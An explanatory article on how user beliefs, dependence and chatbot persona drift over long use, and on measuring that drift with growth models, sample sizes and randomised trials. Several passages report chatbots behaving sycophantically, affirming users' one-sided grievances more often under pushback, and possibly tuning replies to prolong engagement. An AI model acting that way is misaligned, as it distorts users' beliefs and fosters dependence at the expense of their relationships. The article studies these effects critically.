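# Slow drift in long relationships between people and AI systems, and how to detect it

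## What can change over weeks of talking to an AI

Many people use the same chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for months or years, first for work and then often for private matters too. Over that time, a user's beliefs or dependence on the chatbot can gradually change, and so can the character the chatbot shows towards that user. Both kinds of change are called drift. Identifying drift requires a baseline, meaning how things stood at the start, and a comparison, because people also change their minds and habits for reasons unrelated to AI.

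Dana, an invented user, handles orders for a furniture wholesaler. In March she starts using a chatbot to tidy spreadsheets and soften emails to suppliers. In the third week she asks for help with a message to a colleague who took credit for her work, and mentions that she has slept badly over it. The chatbot writes the message and adds two kind sentences about her sleep. A week later she brings up the colleague again. By mid-April she is describing arguments with her sister, and the chatbot, which has stored the sister's name and some of the history, continues from their earlier conversations. By late May she tells the chatbot most things first and rings her sister about half as often. She has also become certain that the colleague is working against her. A stranger reading any one of these conversations would probably find nothing odd in it.

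*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people usually come to depend on a chatbot emotionally through ordinary tasks, and rarely set out to find comfort in one. They ask for a draft of an apology and let slip that they feel guilty, or they prepare questions for a doctor and reveal that they are frightened, and the chatbot responds to the feeling as well as the task.

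A sizable minority of AI use is personal. Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% came from people asking what they should do in their own lives (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026). Other figures are higher because they measure different things. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) reports that life advice makes up 15% of ChatGPT conversations, citing an internal OpenAI document. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) counted people instead of conversations and found that 27% of American adults online had used AI for some social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months. That group includes people who only wanted entertainment, but 38% of it, or about one online adult in ten, had asked for personal advice.

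### Beliefs, dependence and persona

Beliefs, such as Dana's opinion of her colleague, are the first thing that can drift. They may concern the world, other people, the user herself or the chatbot. The cases that reach the news are extreme. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes users whose delusions grew as a chatbot affirmed grandiose or paranoid ideas. Journalists pick such cases because they are striking, so the cases show that something can happen but not how often. A less dramatic and probably far more common shift is in what people believe a chatbot is good for. For example, someone who never thought of a chatbot as a source of comfort might get some comfort from it and revise that view.

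Dependence on an AI means continuing to want it or rely on it, and finding that hard to give up. An accountant may open a chatbot forty times a day without being dependent on it, if they don't mind when the service goes down. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines signs of dependence including tolerance, where a person needs more of the activity to get the same effect, and withdrawal, the unpleasant feelings that follow when the activity stops or suddenly drops. Wanting can also diverge from liking, the pleasure an experience gives, which is why a four-week British trial tracked the two separately.

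The third kind of drift is in the model's persona, the character and manner it shows in its replies. By default, this is the persona of a helpful assistant. Ordinary use does not normally retrain the model, but its persona can still shift because its context changes. The context is the text the model reads before it writes, including the conversation so far. After forty confidences and forty tender replies in one session (a single sitting of conversation), the next reply tends to be tender too.

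Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation, so it is less likely to answer frankly once it has flattered the user. Anthropic used this tendency to make a test harder. Its researchers took real conversations in which older Claude models had flattered the user and gave part of each to a newer model as if the newer model had written the replies itself. Other researchers test for persona drift without a human user by asking a model the same questions early and late in a long exchange.

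Without memory, the information about a user that a system stores and carries from one session to the next, each session would start from scratch. With memory, Dana's chatbot in May starts each conversation already knowing about the sister. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, conclude that a user at interaction 500 is talking to a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at interaction 10, partly because of the user's own earlier behaviour. They also point out that the provider can update the model without telling anyone. To Dana, a silent update and a slow adaptation to her could look much the same, so anyone measuring persona drift has to know which model version produced each reply.

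### How one change feeds another

These changes can drive one another. When Dana tells the AI something personal, what she says enters its context and perhaps its memory. The next reply can then be more specific to her life, and it reads as warmer and more understanding. She comes back sooner and tells it more. Hwang and colleagues trace the human side of this to social penetration theory, an old idea in psychology that people grow closer by sharing personal information and share more as they grow closer.

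The best evidence that such a loop can change people in ordinary use comes from a study run with OpenAI and summarised by Shi and colleagues. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days, and said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for the AI rose by 11.6%. Among those free to choose their topic, the figures were 5.4% and 9.5%. Preferences changed little in the group assigned to non-personal topics. So time spent with a chatbot doesn't seem to be enough to cause the shift, and what people talk about matters a good deal. These are stated preferences, though, and someone who says they would rather talk to an AI may still talk to friends.

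Survey results are consistent with the same account but can't confirm it. In Rainie and Husser's sample, 29% of daily users said the AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, compared with 10% of those who used it a few times a week or month. Daily use may have led people to see the AI as a friend, or people who already saw it that way may have started using it daily.

A user's beliefs become part of the loop through sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user says or believes, whether or not it is warranted. Anthropic measured it with a classifier, in this case a language model that labeled conversations based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations where people sought guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. One typical failure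 was agreeing that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

Sycophancy was also more common when users pushed back against Claude's answer, appearing in 18% of those conversations and 9% of the rest. This is a correlation, and people may push back most in the conversations that are hardest to handle well. Still, it suggests how Dana could have become so certain. The surer she is about her colleague, the more she objects to a doubtful reply, which makes her more likely to get agreement and become surer still. In a formal model by Chandra and colleagues, even an ideally rational user can come to believe something false.

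In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) proposes that every reply rests on a guess about what the user really needs. The reply stays in the context and informs the next guess. The user's approval ("you understand me so well") strengthens some of these guesses, and over time they can together outweigh the user's latest message. Yao imagines a worker who tells a chatbot at midnight that he is exhausted and will not write a report due in the morning. After weeks of conversation that revealed how much he fears for his job, the chatbot treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to get the report done. He eventually gives in, writes it, and trusts the chatbot more.

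The scene shows that drift can be hard to notice because it can feel like improvement to the user. The replies need less explaining and seem better attuned. But Yao also claims that systems choose their replies to keep the user talking, and the paper, which is conceptual and contains no measurements, can't support that. Whether a given model does this depends on how its developer trained it.

### Why tests of single conversations miss it

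The simplest way to test a chatbot is to send it a message and grade the reply. Yao observes that research has mostly studied isolated outputs and short tasks like this. Dana's chatbot might pass such a test every day from March to May. Suppose that her wish to confide in it rises by one point a week on a hundred-point scale, while her answers vary randomly by five points from day to day. No one could detect the change between two neighbouring sessions. After two months her wish to confide has risen by eight points, but only someone who recorded her starting point could see it.

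Hwang and colleagues ran into a real example. They asked 110 people who already had AI companions to chat once a week, for four weeks, with a plain chatbot built for the study. At first the participants saw it quite differently from their own companions. From the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge. A study that stopped after one session would have reported the difference and missed the convergence. (These were people practised at bonding with software, so newcomers might take longer or never get there.)

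Regulation can have the same gap. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have safeguards. Shi and colleagues criticise it for targeting harms within single interactions, when the risk they describe builds up across many.

Training on enough immediate ratings can also teach a model to please users now, even where that serves them badly later. Developers commonly collect judgements of a model's replies, from paid raters or from users who press a thumbs-up button, and then adjust the model to make replies like the approved ones more likely. One reply to Dana's complaint about her colleague might agree that he is undermining her, while another might ask how he would describe the same meeting. If she rates them on the spot, she may well rate the first higher. The harm to her working relationship appears weeks later, and no one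 will trace it back to a reply in April and mark that reply down. Shi and colleagues add that commercial pressure pushes in the same direction, since companies have reason to optimise for time spent, message volume and return visits.

Developers can train models to be less sycophantic. Anthropic built training scenarios from the ways people push back in relationship conversations, and the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was half as sycophantic as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance. Much else changed between the two models, so the company does not say how much of the drop came from the new training data.

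### What makes a change a problem

Someone who has used a chatbot for two months will usually have learned something, come to trust it more and formed a habit or two. Most of these changes may be welcome. To judge that a change is bad, we need a standard, and people use four.

Accuracy is a good standard for judging drift in beliefs that someone can check. If a user's idea of a safe medicine dose moves towards the correct one, the drift is good, and growing trust in the chatbot is reasonable as long as its answers deserve it. The standard doesn't work for questions like whether to leave a job. It is also hard to apply to Dana's beliefs about her colleague, because neither the chatbot nor a researcher reading her conversations has heard his side.

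The user's own considered wishes are a better guide to dependence. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, searched 140,000 prompts from the donated chat histories of 52 people for places where they had handed a personal judgement or decision over to the AI. Many had not realised how much they did this, and said they were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. The group is small, and a report that labels your behaviour as reliance may itself prompt some regret. But the worry is widespread even without such a report. In a May 2026 survey of American adults who use chatbots, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 39% thought they were growing overly dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

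Even so, wellbeing often improves, at least in the short run. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that among people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to it, and 35% said it at times agrees with them too much. One respondent, isolated by poor health, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." This is dependence by most definitions, but whether it is harmful depends on what the respondent's days would be like without the chatbot, which a one-time survey can't measure.

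The natural standard for judging changes in persona is the provider's stated design. Anthropic says that Claude should speak frankly and should avoid both sycophancy and encouraging excessive engagement, so a Claude that flatters more in week eight than in week one has drifted from that description, whatever the user thinks of it. This standard is the easiest of the four to test because it is written down. But the company sets it, so a chatbot sold as a devoted companion could meet its stated design fully while its users stop calling their friends.

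The standards can give different results for the same person. Dana feels better in May than she did in March, but if asked to think it over, she might say that she wants the calls with her sister back. A researcher who chooses between those two standards after seeing the results can report that she was helped or that she was harmed, so researchers have to choose a standard before the first measurement.

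## Turning drift into a number

Suppose again that Dana's wish to confide in her chatbot rises by one point a week, or eight points in two months. Some of that rise may be due to her bad spring at work. To find out how much the chatbot added, researchers compare users with similar people who don't have one, and use a formula to separate the change both groups shared from the change only the users had.

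The usual formula is a growth model, a statistical model that has nothing to do with the language models behind chatbots. In its simplest form:

score = personal starting level + personal slope × time + extra slope × exposure × time + noise

In symbols, the score of person i at time t is Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢt + cEᵢt + eᵢₜ. The starting level a is the person's score at time zero, and the slope b is how much it would change per week without the exposure. E is 1 for people exposed to the chatbot and 0 for everyone else, so the extra slope c applies only to the exposed. The noise e is any temporary influence on a single answer, such as a bad night's sleep or a careless tap on the screen.

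If similar people without a chatbot rise by 0.4 points a week, the extra slope is 0.6 points a week. Over eight weeks the users gain eight points, of which 4.8 are drift attributable to the chatbot and 3.2 would have happened anyway. This is an average over many users, and nobody can observe how Dana would have changed without her chatbot.

Each person needs their own slope because people change at different rates. If half of a group rises by a point a week and the other half falls by a point a week, the average slope is zero even though everyone has changed. An analyst who gives everyone the same slope will also overestimate how precise the result is, because twenty answers from one person are weaker evidence than one answer from each of twenty people.

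The difference between raw change and extra slope decided how to read a five-day experiment at Google DeepMind. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss their relationships with a chatbot once a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile from an intake survey, and a third group's knew nothing about them. Closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a session in all three groups. A company that had tested only the chatbot with memory might have credited memory with the whole rise. The extra slope for memory was 0.03, with a standard error of the same size, so it was indistinguishable from zero. (It could also have been as high as 0.09, more than half of the shared rise, so the experiment doesn't show that memory has no effect.)

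Everyone in that experiment talked to a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the shared rise came from using AI at all. In a 28-day ChatGPT study of 981 people, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that participants ended up slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. This study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as the researchers concede.

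### A worked example

In the four-week British trial mentioned earlier, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*) gave some participants a relationship-seeking AI and others a colder, more formal version. The relationship-seeking AI presented itself as a friend through simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. After each weekday conversation, participants rated how engaging the AI was from 0 to 100.

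The first rating came after the first conversation, when the AI had already made an impression, so the formula needs another term for the gap between the groups at the first measurement. That gap was 11 points in favour of the relationship-seeking AI. From then on, its ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the colder AI rose by 0.19, so the gap shrank by 0.36 points a session. At that rate, the gap shrinks by about 6.8 points over the 19 steps from session 1 to session 20 (19 × 0.36). That leaves 4.2 points, in line with the gap of about 4 that the researchers report.

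A test after one conversation would have found that people rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points higher than the colder one. The gap averaged 7.4 points over the month, and by the end it was less than half its initial size. Tracking only the relationship-seeking AI would have understated the narrowing, because its ratings fell by just 3 points. More than half of the narrowing came from people warming to the colder AI.

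If both trends continued in a straight line, the colder AI would become the more engaging one in the seventh week. But the trial lasted four weeks, and the slopes over that period are a poor guide to later weeks.

### Shapes that a straight line hides

Drift can be steady, come early and level off, or arrive suddenly after weeks of calm. An analyst can fit a straight line to any of these patterns, but the line will describe only steady drift well.

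In the British trial, people's view of the AI as a friend or a tool seems to have formed within the first week and changed little after that, so the slope from week one to week four was close to zero, even though the relationship-seeking AI had moved people well towards "friend". Measuring before the first session and several times in the first few days can catch an early shift like this. Fang and colleagues took their "initial" score for emotional dependence after a week of use, so any dependence that formed in that week became part of the baseline.

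Sadness at the end of each week's conversations followed a different pattern, rising mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI. Kirk and colleagues report an average rise of 1.9 points a week, which could be mistaken for a gradual build-up with use.

A change can also reverse between measurements. In the weekly study by Hwang and colleagues, engagement with the plain chatbot was 0.28 points lower in week one than engagement with people's own companions, on a seven-point scale. The gap grew to 0.70 in week two, then shrank to 0.58 in week three and 0.28 in week four. A study that measured only in weeks one and four would have found no change. A straight line fitted to the ratings also showed no change, with a slope of 0.000, while a curve fitted to the same ratings showed a clear dip and recovery.

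*An umbrella review of psychological capacity and mental health trajectories* explains that two measurements give only a difference, and that it takes three or more to summarise an underlying trend. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. They acknowledge that their data don't show what happened between the two surveys.

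Fitting more than one pattern of change over time is an easy precaution. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day study of a companion agent, estimates both a daily slope and the difference between week one and week two. Neither showed a clear change in the number of sessions per day. This null result is informative because the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out a steady change of more than about 0.2 sessions a day over the fortnight.

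### How many people it takes

Small drift needs large studies. For comparing the averages of two groups, the guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives this formula for the number of people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's scores spread. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The top of the fraction comes to about 15.7. Dividing by 0.2² gives 393 people per group, and halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples that to about 1,570.

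These numbers count only the people who finish, so a study has to recruit more. The last column below uses the 63% one-year dropout rate from Zhang and colleagues' study.

| Difference (standard deviations) | Finishing, per group | Starting, if 10% leave | Starting, if 63% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 70 | 170 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 195 | 472 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 437 | 1,060 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,745 | 4,232 |

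The length of a drift study matters as much as its size. The chatbot in Dana's example adds 0.6 points a week. If scores have a standard deviation of 24 points, that comes to 0.1 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.2 after eight. An eight-week study therefore needs a quarter as many people as a four-week one, if the drift is steady and few people drop out.

Adjusting for each person's starting score also shrinks the required sample, multiplying it by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between starting and final scores. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it.

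Kirk and colleagues had between 394 and 402 people at each of five levels of relationship-seeking. Their main comparison pooled the two warmer levels against the two colder ones, with about 800 people on each side. By the same formula, that is enough to detect a difference of about 0.14. Akbulut and colleagues planned for effects of 0.3, with 380 people per group, and ended with about 330. Their null results are decent evidence against large effects of personalisation, but they could easily have missed an effect of 0.1.

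### How a slope can mislead

A large sample doesn't correct for dropout if the people who leave differ from those who stay. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 439 of 1,182 people answered the second survey. Much of the loss happened because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment site. But people who had used chatbots intensively were less likely to return, and so were people with higher wellbeing. Average wellbeing falls when happier people leave, even if nobody feels worse, and dependence seems to fade when the most attached users leave.

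Comparing the first scores of people who left with those of people who stayed will often reveal bias from dropout. Zhang and colleagues then applied a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. This correction can't remove bias from anything the first survey didn't record. Losing fewer people is better, for example by paying them to finish, as is continuing to survey those who stop using the chatbot. In Zhang's study, 108 of the returning participants had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers kept them in the analysis with their use set to zero.

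Dropout should also be similar across groups, as it was in the British trial and the DeepMind experiment, which each lost about a tenth of their participants. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because a warm AI and a cold one could drive away equal numbers of quite different people.

Regression to the mean affects any study that selects people for extreme scores. Some people score high because they are having an unusually bad week, which has passed by the next measurement. Suppose that the average loneliness score is 50, that a study recruits people who scored 80, and that the correlation between two measurements is 0.7. Their expected second score is 50 + 0.7 × 30, or 71, a nine-point improvement even if the chatbot has no effect. *Regression toward the mean* warns that such changes are easily mistaken for real drift. When regression is the cause, the most extreme scorers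 move most towards the average, whether or not they were exposed to the chatbot. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends using a control group or examining periods without any intervention. In a chatbot study, the control group must have met the same cut-off score.

People may also come to understand a question differently. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, describe research in which people who repeatedly answered the same anxiety questions came to set a higher bar for calling themselves anxious. Strong experiences can also change how people use a rating scale. After one extraordinarily tender conversation, a user might give 60 to a chat that they would have rated 80 the week before. Ratings may then fall while behaviour stays the same. Stone and colleagues report that asking people at the end to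 re-rate how they felt at the start has not reduced the bias. Researchers can instead have everyone rate the same written conversation at each measurement and see whether those ratings change.

Asking people questions can also change them. A weekly question about whether you feel sad that the conversations have ended may make you wonder whether you do. People also rush when they have to answer repeatedly. In one study that Stone and colleagues cite, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires in a week.

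Some studies find that first answers run high, which makes later answers look like a decline, but *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no such effect on either kind of rating scale. If the effect is the same in every group, it cancels out of the extra slope. It could not by itself have made ratings of one AI fall and ratings of the other rise in the British trial. But *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* cautions that comparisons with a control group may be affected too. A practice questionnaire before the baseline is an easy precaution, and questioning a randomly chosen subgroup less often would show whether the questions themselves have an effect.

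Finally, the chatbot may change during a study. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts how OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, and users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion called its successors "cold" and "robotic". Researchers running a study that summer might have recorded a sudden loss of attachment and attributed it to weeks of use. Staggering the start dates makes an update easy to recognise, because the break falls on the same calendar date for everyone, however long each person has taken part.

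The most reliable protection is to control the model, as Kirk and colleagues did by using one open-weight model throughout, meaning one that anyone can download and run unchanged. Researchers who depend on a company's servers can at least watch for updates. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the most likely next fragments of text. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method tests whether their averages have moved by more than chance would explain. The team checked 189 hosted models every hour for over four months and detected changes at several providers, including nine across the 14 models they tracked at one company. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. However, the method doesn't identify what changed,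 and it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. These were available for 23% of the models the team could reach through one large gateway.

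## Which study designs can show that the AI caused the change

The extra slope in a growth model is due to the chatbot only if people with and without one would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That is unlikely when people choose for themselves. Someone who starts confiding in a chatbot may be lonelier than average or, like Dana, having a bad spring at work, and no questionnaire measures every such difference. Assigning the chatbot at random makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If similar people then drop out of both groups, a later difference too large to be chance is due to being given the chatbot.

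Some researchers have randomly assigned which chatbot people talk to, whether they talk to one at all, or whether they give up AI for a while. Others have assigned nothing and followed people for a year. Some of the results seem to conflict, often because the studies compared AI use with different things.

### Assigning the kind of chatbot

In their four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues assigned each of the 981 participants both a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). This made nine combinations, with about 109 people in each. Crossing the two assignments requires fewer participants than testing mode and topic in separate trials, because everyone counts in both comparisons. Each comparison therefore has about 327 people per group.

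Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of either assignment on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use, although both the AI and the participants behaved differently across the versions. In a simple comparison of averages, groups of 327 give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Adjusting for starting scores lowers that to 0.16 if starting and final scores correlate at 0.7. The trial is therefore decent evidence against large differences between the versions, but it could easily have missed a difference of 0.1. The choice of outcome may matter too, since personal topics did shift people's preferences towards confiding in an AI, as mentioned earlier.

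The trial's other main finding was that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The trial assigned versions at random, but participants decided how long to chat, so this finding can't show whether heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were having a hard month may have turned to the chatbot more. Dana, for example, talks to hers most in the weeks when she has argued with her sister.

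Adjusting for starting scores isn't enough to show that a chatbot caused a change in loneliness. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone, and 100 people begin the month with a loneliness score of 50. In the second week, 20 of them go through a break-up. They start chatting for 15 minutes a day instead of five and finish the month at 60, while everyone else stays at 50. The adjustment doesn't change this ten-point gap between heavy users and the rest, because everyone started with the same score. Now suppose the chatbot comforted those 20 people and took three points off their loneliness. It would still look harmful, because they would finish at 57 and everyone else at 50.

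To find out what heavy use does, researchers would have to assign it, for example by asking some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty. Fang's participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, so even without self-selection, researchers could learn little from their data about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. An experiment with assigned minutes might still miss any harm that comes from chatting until two in the morning and being unable to stop, because its participants would be chatting to complete a task.

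Assigning people to different kinds of chatbot works best when the versions differ sharply. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend* describes experiments in which a deliberately useless bot had no effect on loneliness, a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it slightly, and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it most. After a single 15-minute conversation, the reduction was about the same as that from talking to another person, and the benefit appeared again when people had such conversations every day for a week. These results show that warmth can affect how people feel in the short run, but not whether the same people would have been less lonely after a month or two of such conversations.

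Like the DeepMind experiment on memory, trials that only compare chatbots can't detect a harm or benefit that all the versions share.

### Assigning a chatbot or something else

To test whether chatbot use has any effect, researchers need a comparison group that goes without it, and they have to decide what that group does instead. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Both groups thus had a new daily habit that involved typing alone on a screen. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups kept to the task on about 6.6 days a week.

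The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health at any point, or in how participants rated the activity's effect on their relationships. This is weak evidence that the groups were the same, because with 78 and 77 people finishing in the two groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for ten minutes a day.

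The groups did differ on one measure, how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now". On days 7 and 14, the Replika users scored about 1.95 on a five-point scale, against 1.5 for the word-game players. By day 21 the difference was gone. The earlier difference might mean that Replika made people keener to see their friends, or that it left them wanting something it couldn't provide. It might also be partly luck, since the researchers ran about 18 such comparisons, and roughly one in twenty will look significant by chance.

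Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a correlation. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But nobody assigned people to see it as humanlike, so this finding has the same weakness as Fang's about heavy use. Word-game players who attributed a mind to the games also tended to report a bigger effect on their social lives, though the link was weaker, so perhaps some people simply give higher ratings to everything. Seeing the chatbot as humanlike also had no significant link with scores on the social health scale, whose questions were about people's relationships and didn't mention the chatbot.

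#### Compared with what?

A study's result can depend on what the AI is compared with. In an experiment at the University of British Columbia, Li (2025) assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks (*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some texted a chatbot instructed to listen actively and show empathy, and some wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

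If the study had only measured the chatbot group before and after, Sam would have seemed to help a little. Sam had no effect compared with the journal, and did seven percentage points worse than the human peer. All three results are correct. A university that could pair up its new students would be unwise to give them a chatbot instead. If it would otherwise offer nothing, a chatbot would probably do little harm and little good.

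Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that Sam's messages contained more empathy than those of the human peers, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain why Sam fell short. Students' moods improved after texting either one. Students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, so the researchers suspect that giving support matters as well as getting it. The experiment can't confirm this, because the human peers differed from Sam in other ways. The paired students had met briefly in the laboratory, they lived on the same campus, and a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. Most participants also weren't very lonely at the start, so severely lonely people might respond differently.

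#### A month of personal conversations

By far the largest experiment of this kind took place in France in early 2026. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked. The other half carried on as usual. The treatment group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed relative to the control group, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that there were 12,365 participants and that the treatment group found the conversations pleasant.

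The difference in size could fully explain why this trial found harm and the two smaller ones found nothing. In their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the French team expected about 4,000 people per group to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. Li's trial, with about 100 people per group, could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 or more. If a chatbot raised loneliness by 0.1, the French trial would probably detect it and the Canadian one would probably miss it. A statistically significant effect in such a large trial may still be too small for most participants to notice in their own lives.

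The plan also set out in advance how the results could go either way. Talking to an AI might help people sort out their feelings or keep them dwelling on their problems, and it might encourage them to see friends or replace seeing them. The results fit the pessimistic possibility in both cases. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that an AI may sometimes reinforce a grievance, leaving someone less inclined to ring a friend. This resembles Dana's story, but the researchers never saw the conversations, so they can't check whether it happened.

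A more basic uncertainty is whether the AI caused the change at all, because the treatment group also had to spend time every day on their own feelings and worries. Four weeks of writing about the same things in a diary might have made people gloomier too. To separate the two explanations, the French trial would have needed a third group who wrote about personal matters for as long as the others spent chatting. Li's journal group is a model for this, although a single sentence a day would be too little here.

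Not everyone in such a trial follows the instructions, and some of the control group will confide in an AI anyway. The French team planned to compare everyone according to their assignment, whether or not they complied, a method called intention-to-treat analysis. Comparing only those who complied would bring self-selection back in, because people who keep up a daily task for a month are not a random subset. The intention-to-treat result is the effect of being asked to chat, and a simple division turns it into an estimate of the effect of chatting:

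effect of use = effect of assignment on the outcome ÷ effect of assignment on use

Suppose assignment raises loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations, and 60% of the treatment group have daily personal conversations with an AI, compared with 10% of the control group. Assignment has changed the behaviour of half the people, and the estimated effect on them is 0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12 standard deviations. This calculation is valid only if the request affects loneliness solely by changing how much people chat. It also requires an accurate measure of use, and the French participants recorded their own use.

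They also filled in surveys only before and after the trial, so the results can't show whether loneliness rose gradually over the month or jumped in the first week.

### Assigning abstention

Experiments that introduce people to AI are getting harder to run because so many people already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one. The participants mostly used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

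A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. It also checked each person's ChatGPT history, which includes conversations held on a phone. Among people who finished the study, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group stuck to their assignment.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People who gave up AI for 14 days also met more people in person and felt more socially supported, and the gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. They spent no less time working. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations.

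The two figures don't show that the benefit grew after people went back to AI. The first averages several surveys over the fortnight, while the second comes from the 442 people who answered a later survey. The margins of error are also wide, from about 0.01 to 0.19 for the first and from 0.03 to 0.30 for the second, so the true effect may well have stayed the same or shrunk.

It isn't clear why the effect lasted. The 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group, which would explain it, but the difference was not significant among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data. The 14-day group may have used other assistants for fewer tasks, or kept habits from the break, such as asking a colleague first, after returning to ChatGPT. They may also have overestimated how much they had cut down.

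Zhao and colleagues think that AI had been replacing small exchanges with other people. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues while off AI. These accounts fit the rise in social contact, but only 7.7% of written answers mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. The researchers also found that people who socialised more after a week tended to be less lonely at the end. But participants chose how much to socialise, just as Fang's heavy users chose how much to use AI, so people who already felt better may have gone out more.

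#### Dropout and expectations

More people left the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), perhaps because they could earn a bonus of only $5.71 for abstaining, instead of $80. Lee bounds, which the French team planned to use, show how much this kind of imbalance could bias the result. The analyst removes the loneliest people from the group with the higher completion rate until the two rates match, then repeats the calculation from the full data, removing the least lonely instead. In Zhao's study, that means removing about 36 of the 263 finishers in the 14-day group. If scores follow a bell curve, this shifts the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, more than twice the size of the effect.

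Those are worst cases, and people rarely drop out in exactly the order that would mislead most. Zhao and colleagues got similar results with a less extreme correction, which gives extra weight to finishers who resemble the people who left. Still, paying both groups more equally would have been a cheap way to make the finding more reliable.

Expectations are harder to deal with. In a drug trial, a placebo keeps people from knowing which group they are in, but everyone knows whether they have given up AI. Someone who has read that chatbots isolate people may expect to feel more connected after two weeks without one, and answer accordingly. That expectation may also lead them to arrange to see friends. Their loneliness would then really fall, but because they decided to socialize more, not because they stopped using AI. The one-day control group was supposed to reduce this problem, because its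 members also signed up to abstain and did so briefly. It can't remove the problem, since few people expect one day off to change their life.

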